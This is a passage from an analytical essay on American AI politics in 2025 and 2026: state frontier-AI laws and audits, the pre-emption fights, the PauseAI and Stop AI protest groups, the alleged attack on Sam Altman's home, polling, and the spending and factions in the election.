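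The margin exaggerates the opposition. Ted Cruz of Texas had led the effort to pass the ban, and he voted to remove it once it was clear he had lost. A few Republican objections were enough to defeat the clause, because the party had a narrow majority and needed to pass the rest of the bill. Blocking a policy also takes less agreement than passing one. Bannon and the unions could both oppose a moratorium, but they would probably have struggled to write an AI law together. As with the European coalition against GM food, the alliance held because its members did not have to agree on what the problem was.

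Warnings about extinction were a small part of the public argument. The most effective arguments were about states' rights, children and the power of large companies, concerns that had a following in the Republican Party long before ChatGPT. Safety groups therefore kept the state bills they wanted with help from allies who had other reasons to save them.

Supporters of pre-emption tried again that autumn, this time through the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that pursued some of the same aims without Congress. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for a draft federal law that would override state rules, except those on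 child safety.

The executive order described state regulation as a patchwork and claimed that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, which takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, but it can make a governor hesitate to sign a bill. New York's governor signed a frontier AI law later the same month, and Illinois followed the next summer.

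### Three laws compared

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise him on frontier models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill, helped lead the group. Its June 2025 report recommended that companies disclose more and that outsiders be able to check what they disclosed. The report used the phrase "trust but verify", which Reagan made famous in arms control. Advocacy groups repeated this phrase from the governor's own advisers when they urged him to sign Wiener's new bill, SB 53, according to StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California’s AI bill*.

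SB 53 required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Senator Scott Wiener's office again described the bill as putting the companies' promises into law, but this time that was nearly all it did. Lawmakers had dropped the duty to hold back a dangerous model, the shutdown requirement and, late in the process, a clause on outside audits. According to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, other late concessions cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and barred cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models. The state was itself resisting federal pre-emption at the time. Unions, safety groups and Anthropic supported the bill, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

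In New York, Assemblyman Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes got the RAISE Act through the legislature in June 2025. The bill banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated it down until it resembled SB 53, though with a much shorter deadline for incident reports. Bores then ran for Congress, in a race that drew heavy spending from the AI industry. In November 2026, the trade news site The Paypers reported that the state had opened registration for developers ahead of the law's January 2027 effective date.

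Illinois's SB 315 was the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

| Provision | SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | SB 53, California (2025) | RAISE Act, New York (2025) | SB 315, Illinois (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
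| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Yes |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Civil penalties |
| Open models | Developer had to take care over other people's adapted copies | No such duty; main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million | Duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million | Audits fall on large frontier developers |

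The last row shows what open-source groups gained from the defeat of SB 1047. A revenue threshold exempts universities, nonprofits and small companies, however large their models become. The later laws in California and New York also require developers to describe their own conduct, which the publisher of an open model can do as easily as any other developer. SB 1047 would have made that publisher responsible for what strangers did with the model.

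### Why audits became law

Outside audits were in the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, were missing from the laws of 2025 and became law in Illinois in 2026. The Illinois law is weak evidence that the range of politically possible policies had widened, because the California legislature had already approved audits by a large margin in 2024 and Newsom's veto message did not object to them. The change in 2026 was that a governor signed a bill containing them. The removal of audits from SB 53 is better evidence of resistance than the veto, since it suggests that someone with influence thought them too much to ask.

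Several explanations are plausible:

- Illinois asked for less. Its audits check a company that already has to publish a safety plan, and they begin in 2028. SB 1047 attached them to a duty of care, large fines and a ban on unsafe releases.
- Illinois had less to lose. Few leading AI companies have their headquarters there, so a threat to leave the state, which OpenAI, Meta and Google had all made in California, would have carried little weight.
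- The earlier laws made audits a smaller step. Companies were already writing the documents that an auditor would read, and lawmakers in Illinois could copy most of the text.
- The danger seemed more real by 2026, because models had become much more capable and officials had heard far more about them.
- Demands for a halt may have made audits look like a compromise.

The last explanation, the radical flank effect, has the least support. The bill to ban superintelligence reached Congress only in September 2026, two months after Illinois acted, so it cannot have helped. Campaigners had been calling for a pause since 2023, but that did not save SB 1047 or keep audits in SB 53. Radical demands may still have influenced Illinois legislators earlier, and interviews with them might show this. The modest design of the audits and the state's small AI industry are simpler explanations, and they fit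 the failures as well as the success. However, one state is too few to tell the explanations apart.

### What makes an AI bill partisan

The Senate was nearly unanimous and California's votes crossed party lines, but Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, give reasons to doubt that AI will stay outside the usual party divisions. They surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied four laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed between 2019 and 2022.

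The legislators agreed on general principles. About two thirds thought regulation of AI should start immediately rather than wait, with no significant difference between the parties, and 73 percent considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties disagreed over methods, with 67 percent of Democrats choosing formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less willing than Democrats to increase the government's own expertise in AI.

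Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can set off a partisan fight: how a bill defines the problem, what tools it uses, who speaks for and against it, and which existing policy area it falls into. Each of their cases involves some of these.

Idaho passed a law in 2019 on software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The bill's supporters first argued that the software might be racially biased. When they met resistance, they removed a requirement to show that the software was free of bias and argued only for transparency. The bill then passed the Republican-dominated legislature unanimously. The bail insurance industry, which the software threatened, had helped write the bill.

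In 2019 Illinois passed a bipartisan law requiring employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later some Republicans opposed an amendment requiring certain employers to report applicants' race, even though the amendment carried no penalties. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms pitted insurance companies against civil rights groups and passed on a party-line vote. The next year a stricter bill on facial recognition won some Republican votes. Six academics had testified for it, the industry was poorly organised, and the bill covered schools as well as the police.

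Only about 2 percent of the legislators who received the study's survey answered it. None of them were from California, and all of them answered before ChatGPT was released. All four bills it examined became law, so the study cannot show how partisanship kills a bill.

Its findings still fit the later laws fairly well. Published plans and incident reports are light tools of the kind that both parties accepted in Idaho and in Illinois's first hiring law. Neither party owns the issue of catastrophic cyberattacks, whereas racial discrimination has a long partisan history. Safety advocates who leave bias out of a bill may therefore gain Republican votes but give the ethics camp less reason to support it. The fate of the American safety institute suggests that leaving bias out may not be enough if opponents can still attach it to the safety label.

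Jacobson and colleagues also warn that agreement on light rules may be a "pseudo-consensus". Some Republicans may support a disclosure law because they expect it to prevent stronger rules, and some Democrats because they see it as a first step towards them. Both groups could find some evidence for their view in Illinois, which in 2026 added audits to duties that California had already made law. But the three states with frontier AI laws all had Democratic governors and legislatures, so their experience doesn't show whether Republicans would accept stronger rules after a disclosure law.

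## 2025 and 2026: AI protest groups and the attack on Sam Altman's home

Campaigners who wanted to halt AI development had only a small part in these laws. Volunteers from the protest group PauseAI US wrote to California legislators about SB 1047. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* rates the protesters' contribution to defeating the federal moratorium far below that of Bannon and his followers. The protest groups became widely known because of two men's alleged threats and violence against OpenAI, which police dealt with in November 2025 and April 2026. One man was a founder of a protest group, and the other took part in two groups' online forums.

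### PauseAI and Stop AI

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 and held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute's pause letter inspired the name, and that the institute is now the group's largest funder. PauseAI wants a binding treaty to halt frontier AI development worldwide until people know how to control such systems. It lobbies politicians, organises letters and marches, and forbids members to break the law. PauseAI US, a separate organisation with the same aim, is run by Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who used to work on wild animal welfare.

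Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner founded Stop AI in 2024. They had both been involved in PauseAI, but they wanted to use illegal civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Stop AI wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, and its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. In November 2025 a member of its legal defence team served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre.

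Both groups are small. By mid-2026 PauseAI counted thousands of supporters in more than 15 countries, but it had spent less than $600,000 in three years. *One year of PauseAI UK* puts the British chapter's core at about 20 volunteers who give more than three hours a month, with perhaps 100 others who reliably turn up when asked. The largest march, held by PauseAI and several other organisations in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, compared with 750,000 or more at the 1982 march for the nuclear freeze. Stop AI works mainly in San Francisco and has five co-leaders.

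Other campaigners make equally radical demands without protesting much. ControlAI, a group that lobbies politicians, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence on its home page, *Superintelligent AI*. By December 2025, scores of British parliamentarians had joined a milder call to regulate the most powerful AI systems. The table places the main groups on two scales, one for demands and one for tactics.

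| Group or campaign | Demand | Tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Encode and other supporters of the state laws | Moderate: safety plans, incident reports, audits | Moderate: lobbying |
| ControlAI | Radical: a ban on superintelligence | Moderate: lobbying and petitions |
| PauseAI and PauseAI US | Radical: a worldwide pause on frontier AI | Moderate: lobbying, letters and lawful protest |
| Stop AI | Radical: a permanent ban | Radical but nonviolent: blockades and arrests |

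Judging by Simpson and colleagues' results, PauseAI's radical demand would do little to help or hurt supporters of audits. Stop AI's tactics might have more effect, but its blockades are less like the violence in the American experiments than like the blockades Fuller and colleagues tested in France, which did not help moderates. People also can't compare moderates with a group they have never heard of, and few people had heard of either group before the attack.

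PauseAI's leaders see it as a "change agent", a group that organises the public, rather than as a radical flank. They take the term from the activist Bill Moyer, who thought a movement also needed citizens, reformers and rebels. They see a march as a way to show politicians how many voters care, and they point to a member of the European Parliament who told them she agreed but could not act without public support. If that is how politicians usually think, PauseAI needs large numbers of supporters, which it does not yet have, more than it needs striking tactics.

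### Hunger strikes, a book and a statement

In September 2025 a few activists went on hunger strike against AI companies. Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi spent a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports another strike in India. Trazzi had been to a small, brief PauseAI protest and thought a company could easily ignore it. He asked Demis Hassabis to say that DeepMind would stop releasing frontier models if the other companies did the same.

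His request was therefore conditional and fairly moderate, though his method was extreme. The experiments on radical flanks give little idea of how the public would respond to a hunger strike, because they tested tactics that hurt or inconvenienced other people, while a hunger strike harms only the striker. The strikes got some press coverage, but the companies carried on.

That same month Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book expands on the argument in Yudkowsky's TIME article and calls for an international treaty to stop the development of superhuman AI. It became a *New York Times* bestseller. The title offers a diagnosis and a reason for urgency, but little idea of what readers can do. Benford saw the same imbalance among disarmament activists.

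In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Bannon, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. Altman and Hassabis, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, did not sign this one.

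The demand attracted far more support than a similar PauseAI statement. Some people in the safety camp suspect that the public wants AI slowed down but does not want to be associated with an activist group. The institute also had more money, better contacts and more famous signatories, any of which could explain the difference. Still, the gap suggests that who makes a demand can matter more than how radical it is.

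### The case for outside pressure

Elmore set out her argument in 2023. Safety advocates, she wrote, were playing only an "inside game", in which they took jobs at AI companies, tested models or advised officials. She thought this work would succeed more often if other people demanded a halt from outside, for several reasons:

- Audits and licences look less extreme beside a halt.
- A demand for a halt changes the starting point of the argument. Companies would have to show that a model is safe, where critics now have to show that it is dangerous.
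- Public pressure protects insiders. An organisation that tests a company's models has to worry about losing access to them, and it would worry less if voters were insisting on the tests.

Elmore's main example comes from the animal welfare movement. The Humane League campaigns for companies to improve conditions on farms. If a campaign fails, a more radical group such as Direct Action Everywhere may break into a farm at night, film what it finds and take some animals. Elmore argues that companies make concessions because the alternative is worse for them.

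The experiments tested whether radicals make moderates look better by contrast, but the example is about bargaining. A company that fears a break-in may settle with the moderates even if the public dislikes everyone involved, and a survey of the public would not detect this. This kind of bargaining depends on a threat, and PauseAI rejects the illegal tactics that make Direct Action Everywhere threatening. Stop AI accepts some of them, but a few people sitting in a doorway do OpenAI little harm.

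The experiments give Elmore's first reason little support, but press attention to milder climate measures grew after the fossil fuel divestment campaign. A call for a halt may therefore increase discussion of audits without making them more popular. Elmore also saw a danger in publicity, writing that if Trump said he wanted to "Pause AI", the phrase would become associated with his party overnight and his opponents would turn against it.

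### The case against building a movement

Leicht published his reply to this kind of strategy in September 2025, two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out. He accepts that the public wants AI regulated, but he objects to safety organisations and their funders deliberately building a mass movement, which he thinks would fail in three ways.

He expects other causes to take over a mass movement. Few people will march over technical arguments about loss of control, so organisers would have to recruit people who are angry about jobs, inequality or technology companies, and these recruits would soon set the agenda. The safety camp also changes its policies as the technology changes, which is hard for a mass movement to do. A campaign for a pause at the level of GPT-4 would have been unworkable two years later. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because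 everyone could count the deaths, but nobody can see whether a policy has reduced the risk of extinction.

Some evidence for this comes from within PauseAI. A founder of its Australian branch estimates that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints, though he says the group still focuses on extinction when it talks to politicians. One person who attended the London march complained that PauseAI's speaker never mentioned extinction. These are anecdotes, and the group's central demand has not changed. Its supporters also argue that a popular movement about AI will form anyway, and that it will be better if some of its organisers care about catastrophe.

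Leicht also thinks the movement would look artificial. He attributes the 99 to 1 vote against the federal moratorium to senators' belief that the opposition came from ordinary voters. Supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed that opposition if donors had paid to stir it up, and officials in the Trump administration were already tracking who funded safety groups.

The charge is hard to sustain because PauseAI's three-year total is tiny beside the more than $100 million behind Leading the Future, a network of political committees that technology investors set up in 2025 to elect candidates friendly to AI. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026), who founded a grassroots group, describes such groups as very underfunded compared with the rest of the field. But Leicht is concerned with appearances, and an opponent could truthfully say that a wealthy institute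 is PauseAI's largest funder. The flank experiments did not test whether people support a group less when they learn who funds it, so this part of his argument remains a guess.

His third objection is guilt by association, and it has the best support. Few people know the AI safety camp well, so most will judge it by what its most visible members do. Leicht accepts research showing that radicals can help moderates when the public sees the two as clearly separate, but he doubts the public would separate groups that share a cause, a vocabulary and some of their donors.

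Dasch and colleagues suspected that moderates gain less from contrast with radicals when the public knows that the two groups were once one organisation. Stop AI's founders came from PauseAI, and the two names are easy to confuse. PauseAI and PauseAI US also insist that they are separate, but some critics within the safety camp say only a change of name would convince anyone. It seems unlikely that enough people could tell these groups apart to reach the 71 percent in the earlier break-even example.

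The groups that lobbied for SB 53 and the RAISE Act are further from Stop AI than PauseAI is. Elmore has widened the distance between those groups and PauseAI by publicly telling safety researchers that it is wrong to work for AI companies. Some of the people she has criticized regard this as personal abuse. The quarrel makes cooperation harder, but it may also help outsiders see that there are two camps.

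Leicht would prefer several narrow organisations, each with its own constituency, to one broad movement. His model is Encode, the youth group that co-sponsored SB 1047. A scandal in one narrow group would do less damage to the rest, but each group would have fewer people to call on.

### The November 2025 lockdown

In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner, then 27, was threatening to go to several of the company's offices and murder people. Nobody reported an attack on the offices. According to Goldman, Kirchner had disappeared after allegedly assaulting Matthew Hall, another Stop AI leader, during a dispute in which Kirchner reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Goldman wrote in April 2026 that Kirchner was still missing.

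Stop AI and PauseAI both issued statements condemning violence. Stop AI later said it had removed both its founders in 2025 and that its current leaders were deeply committed to nonviolence. In early December, Reichstadter went to jail for allegedly breaking a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. Stop AI lost most of its momentum.

The episode shows how little control a small protest group can have over the people who speak for it. Kirchner was a founder, so Stop AI could not plausibly deny its connection to him. It could only say that he had broken its rules and that it had removed him. Cathy Rogers, a researcher who helped survey the public about Just Stop Oil, told Transformer that violence in particular can make a whole movement feel tarnished.

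### The attack of April 2026

Prosecutors allege that at about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to an outside gate. They say that within an hour he was at OpenAI's headquarters, threatening to burn it down and kill the people inside. Nobody was hurt, and police arrested him the same day.

The Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) lists state charges that include attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. The charges carry sentences of 19 years to life. Federal prosecutors allege in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that the suspect travelled to the city to kill Altman, and they charged him with offences involving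 explosives and an unregistered firearm. Authorities say he was carrying a document that warned of "our impending extinction" from AI.

He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, and his lawyers dispute the prosecutors' account. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) quotes his public defender calling the case "a property crime at best". At a hearing in July, she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

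Some of what followed is still unclear. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported in June that police were looking for a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel on his behalf and who they thought might have helped him. *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (Barr, 2026) reported that gunfire also struck Altman's home a few days after the attack, when Moreno-Gama was already in custody.

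Moreno-Gama belonged to neither protest group, but he had posted in both groups' online forums. PauseAI said he had joined its public server on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though the group had flagged one as ambiguous. Stop AI said he had joined its forum several months before the attack, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, was told firmly that it would, and stopped posting.

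Both groups condemned the violence, as did the Future of Life Institute. Elmore had been on her way to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and she spent the week answering questions about the suspect. She told Goldman that PauseAI US vets its volunteers, and that the Discord server was global and separate from the channels her group uses to organise. Readers unfamiliar with the movement would probably have remembered only that the suspect had been in a PauseAI chat room.

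In the experiments where moderates gained, people could compare them with a violent organisation. The attack on Altman's home involved no such organisation, only one man accused of acting on a fear that the peaceful groups shared. News reports mentioned those groups because of their connection to him, which encourages readers to associate them with him more than to see the contrast.

### "Doomer" as an accusation

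"Doomer" was already a common insult for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, and some of them had adopted it in self-mockery. A YouTube show that takes the danger seriously is called *Doom Debates*. After the attack, critics could use the label to suggest that such people were dangerous as well as gloomy.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, made this case to Goldman. She said nobody should be surprised if someone takes extreme action when "prominent AI doomers" such as Yudkowsky keep insisting that extinction is imminent. She acknowledged that Elmore had never advocated violence, but said Elmore was "raising the stakes about doom" for young, anxious followers looking for a purpose. Weiss-Blatt considered the November lockdown a warning that the groups should have heeded.

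This argument is more than a smear. Someone who sincerely believes that a company is about to kill everyone can see violence against its executives as self-defence, and Yudkowsky has had to explain more than once why he rejects that conclusion. The authorities' description of the document also suggests that fear of extinction influenced the suspect's choice of target. But thousands of people have joined PauseAI and other groups, and hundreds of thousands have heard the same warnings, without attacking anyone. If the defence is right about his psychosis, he might have fixed on some other fear without those warnings.

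Activists make the opposite prediction. Valerie Sizemore, a co-leader of Stop AI, said the attack made nonviolent organising more important because it gives people "something other than violence to do". Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, also thinks ignoring people's worries about technology can feed resentment and push a few towards extremes. He warned against conflating groups that want a pause with those that want to destroy technology by force.

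The suspect's time on Stop AI's forum fits either view. The rule against violent talk worked in that he stopped posting there, but it evidently did not lead him to a peaceful alternative. One case cannot show whether peaceful groups cause more violence than they prevent. Answering that would require comparing people who joined such groups with equally frightened people who did not.

Since the attack, a senator who hears "doomer" may think of a man accused of attempted murder as well as Yudkowsky, Elmore and the sponsors of an audit law. In his blog post on the day of the attack, Altman wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, and asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". That request could apply to all the companies' critics, including peaceful ones, but he neither encouraged readers to group them with the attacker nor dismissed their concerns.

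### Measuring the effect on opinion

A poll that asked the same question shortly before and shortly after the April 2026 attack might show whether it turned the public against regulation, but the available series do not allow that comparison. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, surveys the public every two years. The share who said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2025, but both surveys came before the attack. By the next survey, opinion could have changed for many other reasons.

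In the week after the 2023 pause letter, YouGov found that between 58 and 61 percent of Americans supported a pause, depending on the wording. The research group Rethink Priorities repeated the poll at about the same time and found 51 percent support. Since their results differed by at least seven points, a change of that size between one pollster's survey before the attack and another's afterwards would be weak evidence that opinion had shifted.

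Even a well-matched pair of polls with 1,000 people in each could miss a real effect, because a change of less than about four points is within the margin of error. The rise in support for Friends of the Earth after Just Stop Oil's motorway protests was smaller than that. The polls would also need to ask people what they thought of PauseAI and Stop AI and whether they had already heard of them, which none of these surveys did.

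Concern about AI still appeared widespread after the attack. *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026), a November article for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue is not yet extremely important to them, which makes it easier for politicians to ignore. Without earlier answers to the same question, these figures cannot show whether the attack affected public opinion.

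There is limited evidence of how allies and legislators reacted. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement of principles for keeping people in charge of AI, was published in March and listed PauseAI alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Institute for Family Studies. In September, five months after the attack, its website still listed all of them. The list may not have been updated, but a partner badly embarrassed by PauseAI could have asked for a change. In Illinois, SB 315 became law three months after the attack, so the attack did not make outside audits politically impossible there.

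## 2026: unions, open-source groups and populists in AI politics

PauseAI, the actors' union and a conservative family institute could all support the Pro-Human AI Declaration in 2026, partly because each was free to decide which danger mattered most. Agreeing on a remedy was harder, especially when it would eliminate some partners' jobs. That year, committees on several sides of the AI debate also spent heavily on American elections. The results were an imperfect test of some of the camps' claims about public opinion.

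### One word, several meanings

*AI Factions*, a guide by Kate Gage, sorts American AI politics into six groups: the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. MAGA Populists are supporters of Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement who distrust technology companies, and Pragmatists focus on the text of bills. Gage directs the Higher Ground Institute, the nonprofit that publishes the guide. She revised it during 2026, and the September edition lists words that several factions use in different senses.

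| Word | Who uses it | What they mean by it |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety" | AI Safety | Preventing extinction |
| | AI Ethics | Preventing bias and discrimination |
| | MAGA Populists | Protecting children |
| | Tech Right | Regulatory capture in disguise, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control |
| "Democratize AI" | Andreessen's investment firm | Open-source models and less regulation |
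| | Mozilla and AI Populists | Public ownership and access |
| "Accountability" | AI Safety | Evaluations of models |
| | AI Populists | Antitrust cases and subpoenas |

A senator who promises "accountability" can therefore please two factions until her staff have to write either a testing rule or an antitrust bill. The list is Gage's own reading, which she presents as a sample without counts of speeches or documents. Curi (2026), in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*, reports a use of "safety" that matches none of the four meanings in the table. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, asked politicians to make safety "as important as innovation", and her example of progress was an agreement between teachers' unions and Microsoft on students' data.

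The guide comes from the progressive side of American politics. Campaigns & Elections' *Progressive Incubator Looks to ‘De-Risk’ New Tech for Campaigns* reports that Higher Ground Labs, a progressive venture fund, set up the Higher Ground Institute with a partner organisation. The fund said in its launch email that the institute would help "propel Democratic groups and the progressive movement forward", and the institute describes its own work as helping progressive organisations. Gage presents AI Populists largely in their own terms, including the phrase "tech oligarchy", but she also reports results that embarrass progressives.

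### Checking the guide's totals

Gage takes her spending figures from a tracker run by the news site Transformer. The tracker's software collects new Federal Election Commission filings every six hours, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*. In the spring, Transformer had counted $11.71 million of spending, about 70 percent of it by committees it labels "pro-innovation". The post-election edition of Gage's *The AI factions* (2026) gives a total of $72.3 million, with $44.4 million from "pro-safety" committees and $27.9 million from "pro-innovation" ones.

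That reversal is believable, since "pro-safety" committees spent $21.3 million on a single New York primary in June. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats from a separate tracker run by the writer Molly White. The two trackers' totals differ by about 9 percent, which is close enough for most purposes.

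Gage's September figure for money raised is less reliable. She put it at more than $185 million, of which committees had spent $55.3 million on candidates, leaving $129.7 million. But her figures for two industry networks, Meta's ($110 million or more) and Leading the Future's ($75.8 million), already add up to that total. The total therefore seems to leave out the safety side's income, while the spending figure almost certainly includes its spending. If so, the industry had more left than she reported.

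Disclosure rules also make the money harder to trace. By April, Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). A linked nonprofit that held about $50 million and had disclosed no donors probably accounts for some of the difference. Citation Needed, White's publication, warns that networks of this kind move money among their own committees in ways that hide where it came from. The safety side was not fully transparent either. In the spring, *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* pointed out that Anthropic's $20 million gift to the nonprofit Public First Action could not legally pay for election spending, and that nobody had disclosed who was paying for the group's affiliated committees.

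### Unions

The Iron Workers, the performers' union and the service workers could all back SB 1047 in 2024 because it had no downside for their members. The disputes of 2026 divided the unions because they were about their members' work. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, had not settled on a single position on AI.

The building trades want the jobs that come from constructing the data centres AI runs on, so they resist calls for a moratorium. An electricians' union would lose contracts if construction stopped, whatever its members think of AI. Manufacturing workers can frame the issue in a way that avoids choosing between jobs and limits on AI. Morning Consult's *Voter Attitudes on AI Headed into 2026* (2025), a poll of 1,800 registered voters posted on the Alliance for American Manufacturing's website, found that 73 percent thought data centre projects should use American-made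 materials to create as many jobs as possible. Voters also worried that AI would reduce manufacturing employment. Someone with both views could support building data centres and restricting what companies do with them.

Two unions of educators, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors, help fund the Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns against candidates who take AI industry money. Its stated goal is to make that money "politically toxic". People from the industry also fund the alliance. It had raised $742,000 by September, including $200,000 from its largest single donor, an OpenAI employee. In October, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reported that a group called Guardrails Action had threatened candidates with "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety rules. The threat resembles the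 bargaining that Elmore admired in the animal welfare movement, but it uses legal means and the penalty is losing an election.

Performers and writers have a third concern, which is consent and payment when companies train models on their work. Their unions, SAG-AFTRA and the Writers Guild of America, are fighting over both. A licensing deal could meet these demands without any testing of frontier models for dangerous abilities, and a law requiring audits could pass with no provision for writers' pay. The unions can still sign a safety group's letter, as SAG-AFTRA did in 2024, but they have no strong reason to insist on its demands.

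Workers' most common worry about AI has no agreed remedy. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, told a panel that young union members in Michigan feared AI would take away the careers they were starting. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports his admission that his side doesn't yet have a robust set of answers. He suggested retraining and rules on AI-related layoffs, but to apply such rules, officials would have to show that AI caused a layoff, which an employer can easily dispute. Benford and Snow would call this a strong diagnosis with a weak plan.

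### The open-source objection

Open-source groups fear that safety rules will leave AI in the hands of a few companies. Matthew Petti made a version of this argument in the libertarian magazine Reason in September 2026. He argues that would-be regulators, including some heads of AI companies, want to keep the technology inside an unaccountable monopoly. He says a ban on uncontrolled research would leave the public knowing less about what AI can do and without the tools to defend itself against harmful uses.

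Petti also doubts the danger said to justify the rules. He questions whether AI will outperform people at every kind of task, whether machines that improve themselves will escape control, and whether greater intelligence would be enough to overcome human institutions. He illustrates the risk of concentration with *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by forecasters in the safety camp. In the happier one, the American government forces the AI laboratories to merge under presidential control, and a benevolent AI ends up running a world government. The forecasters said on publication that they were not recommending this course, so it is a poor guide to what the safety camp wants.

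Petti's argument relies on the "TESCREAL" label, which Gebru and Torres invented to criticise AI companies and the safety camp from the left. He uses it to defend open research against regulation, so the label has become useful to people who want fewer rules on AI development.

Safety advocates reply that a company cannot recall weights it has published, and that the revenue threshold in the California and New York laws already exempts universities and small companies. Many also say they fear concentrations of power themselves, and the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which the Future of Life Institute organised, lists avoiding such concentrations among its aims.

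The strength of these replies depends on the rule being proposed. Petti's objection is weak against a duty to publish a safety plan, because that duty takes nothing away from small developers. It is much stronger against a halt or a ban, because enforcing either would mean watching who has powerful computers and what they do with them. Petti writes about "the AI safety movement" as one thing, so a reader may come to oppose a disclosure law because of an objection to a ban, and the demand for a ban gives open-source groups a reason to distrust the disclosure law too.

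The argument about rules rests on an unsettled question about whether open models help defenders more than attackers. Wide access makes people safer if it helps defenders find and fix weaknesses faster than attackers can exploit them, but not if attackers gain more. The answer could differ between software, which engineers can patch within days, and biological weapons, which have no equivalent fix.

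Open-source groups disagree with one another too. Mozilla wants public investment and public access, while Andreessen's firm mainly wants lighter rules. The firm's two founders gave $25 million each to Leading the Future, and by November Anthropic had given $40 million to the nonprofit behind that group's main rival. People who suspect that AI companies write the rules for their own benefit can point to donations on both sides as evidence.

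### "Pro-human" and the populists

Gage describes AI Populists as the only faction that starts by asking who has power rather than what AI is. They treat surveillance, deepfakes and lost jobs both as real harms and as ways to recruit people to a larger fight against concentrated wealth. MAGA Populists have a similar enemy. They disagree with the left about almost everything else, but in 2025 both sides helped defeat the federal moratorium on state AI laws.

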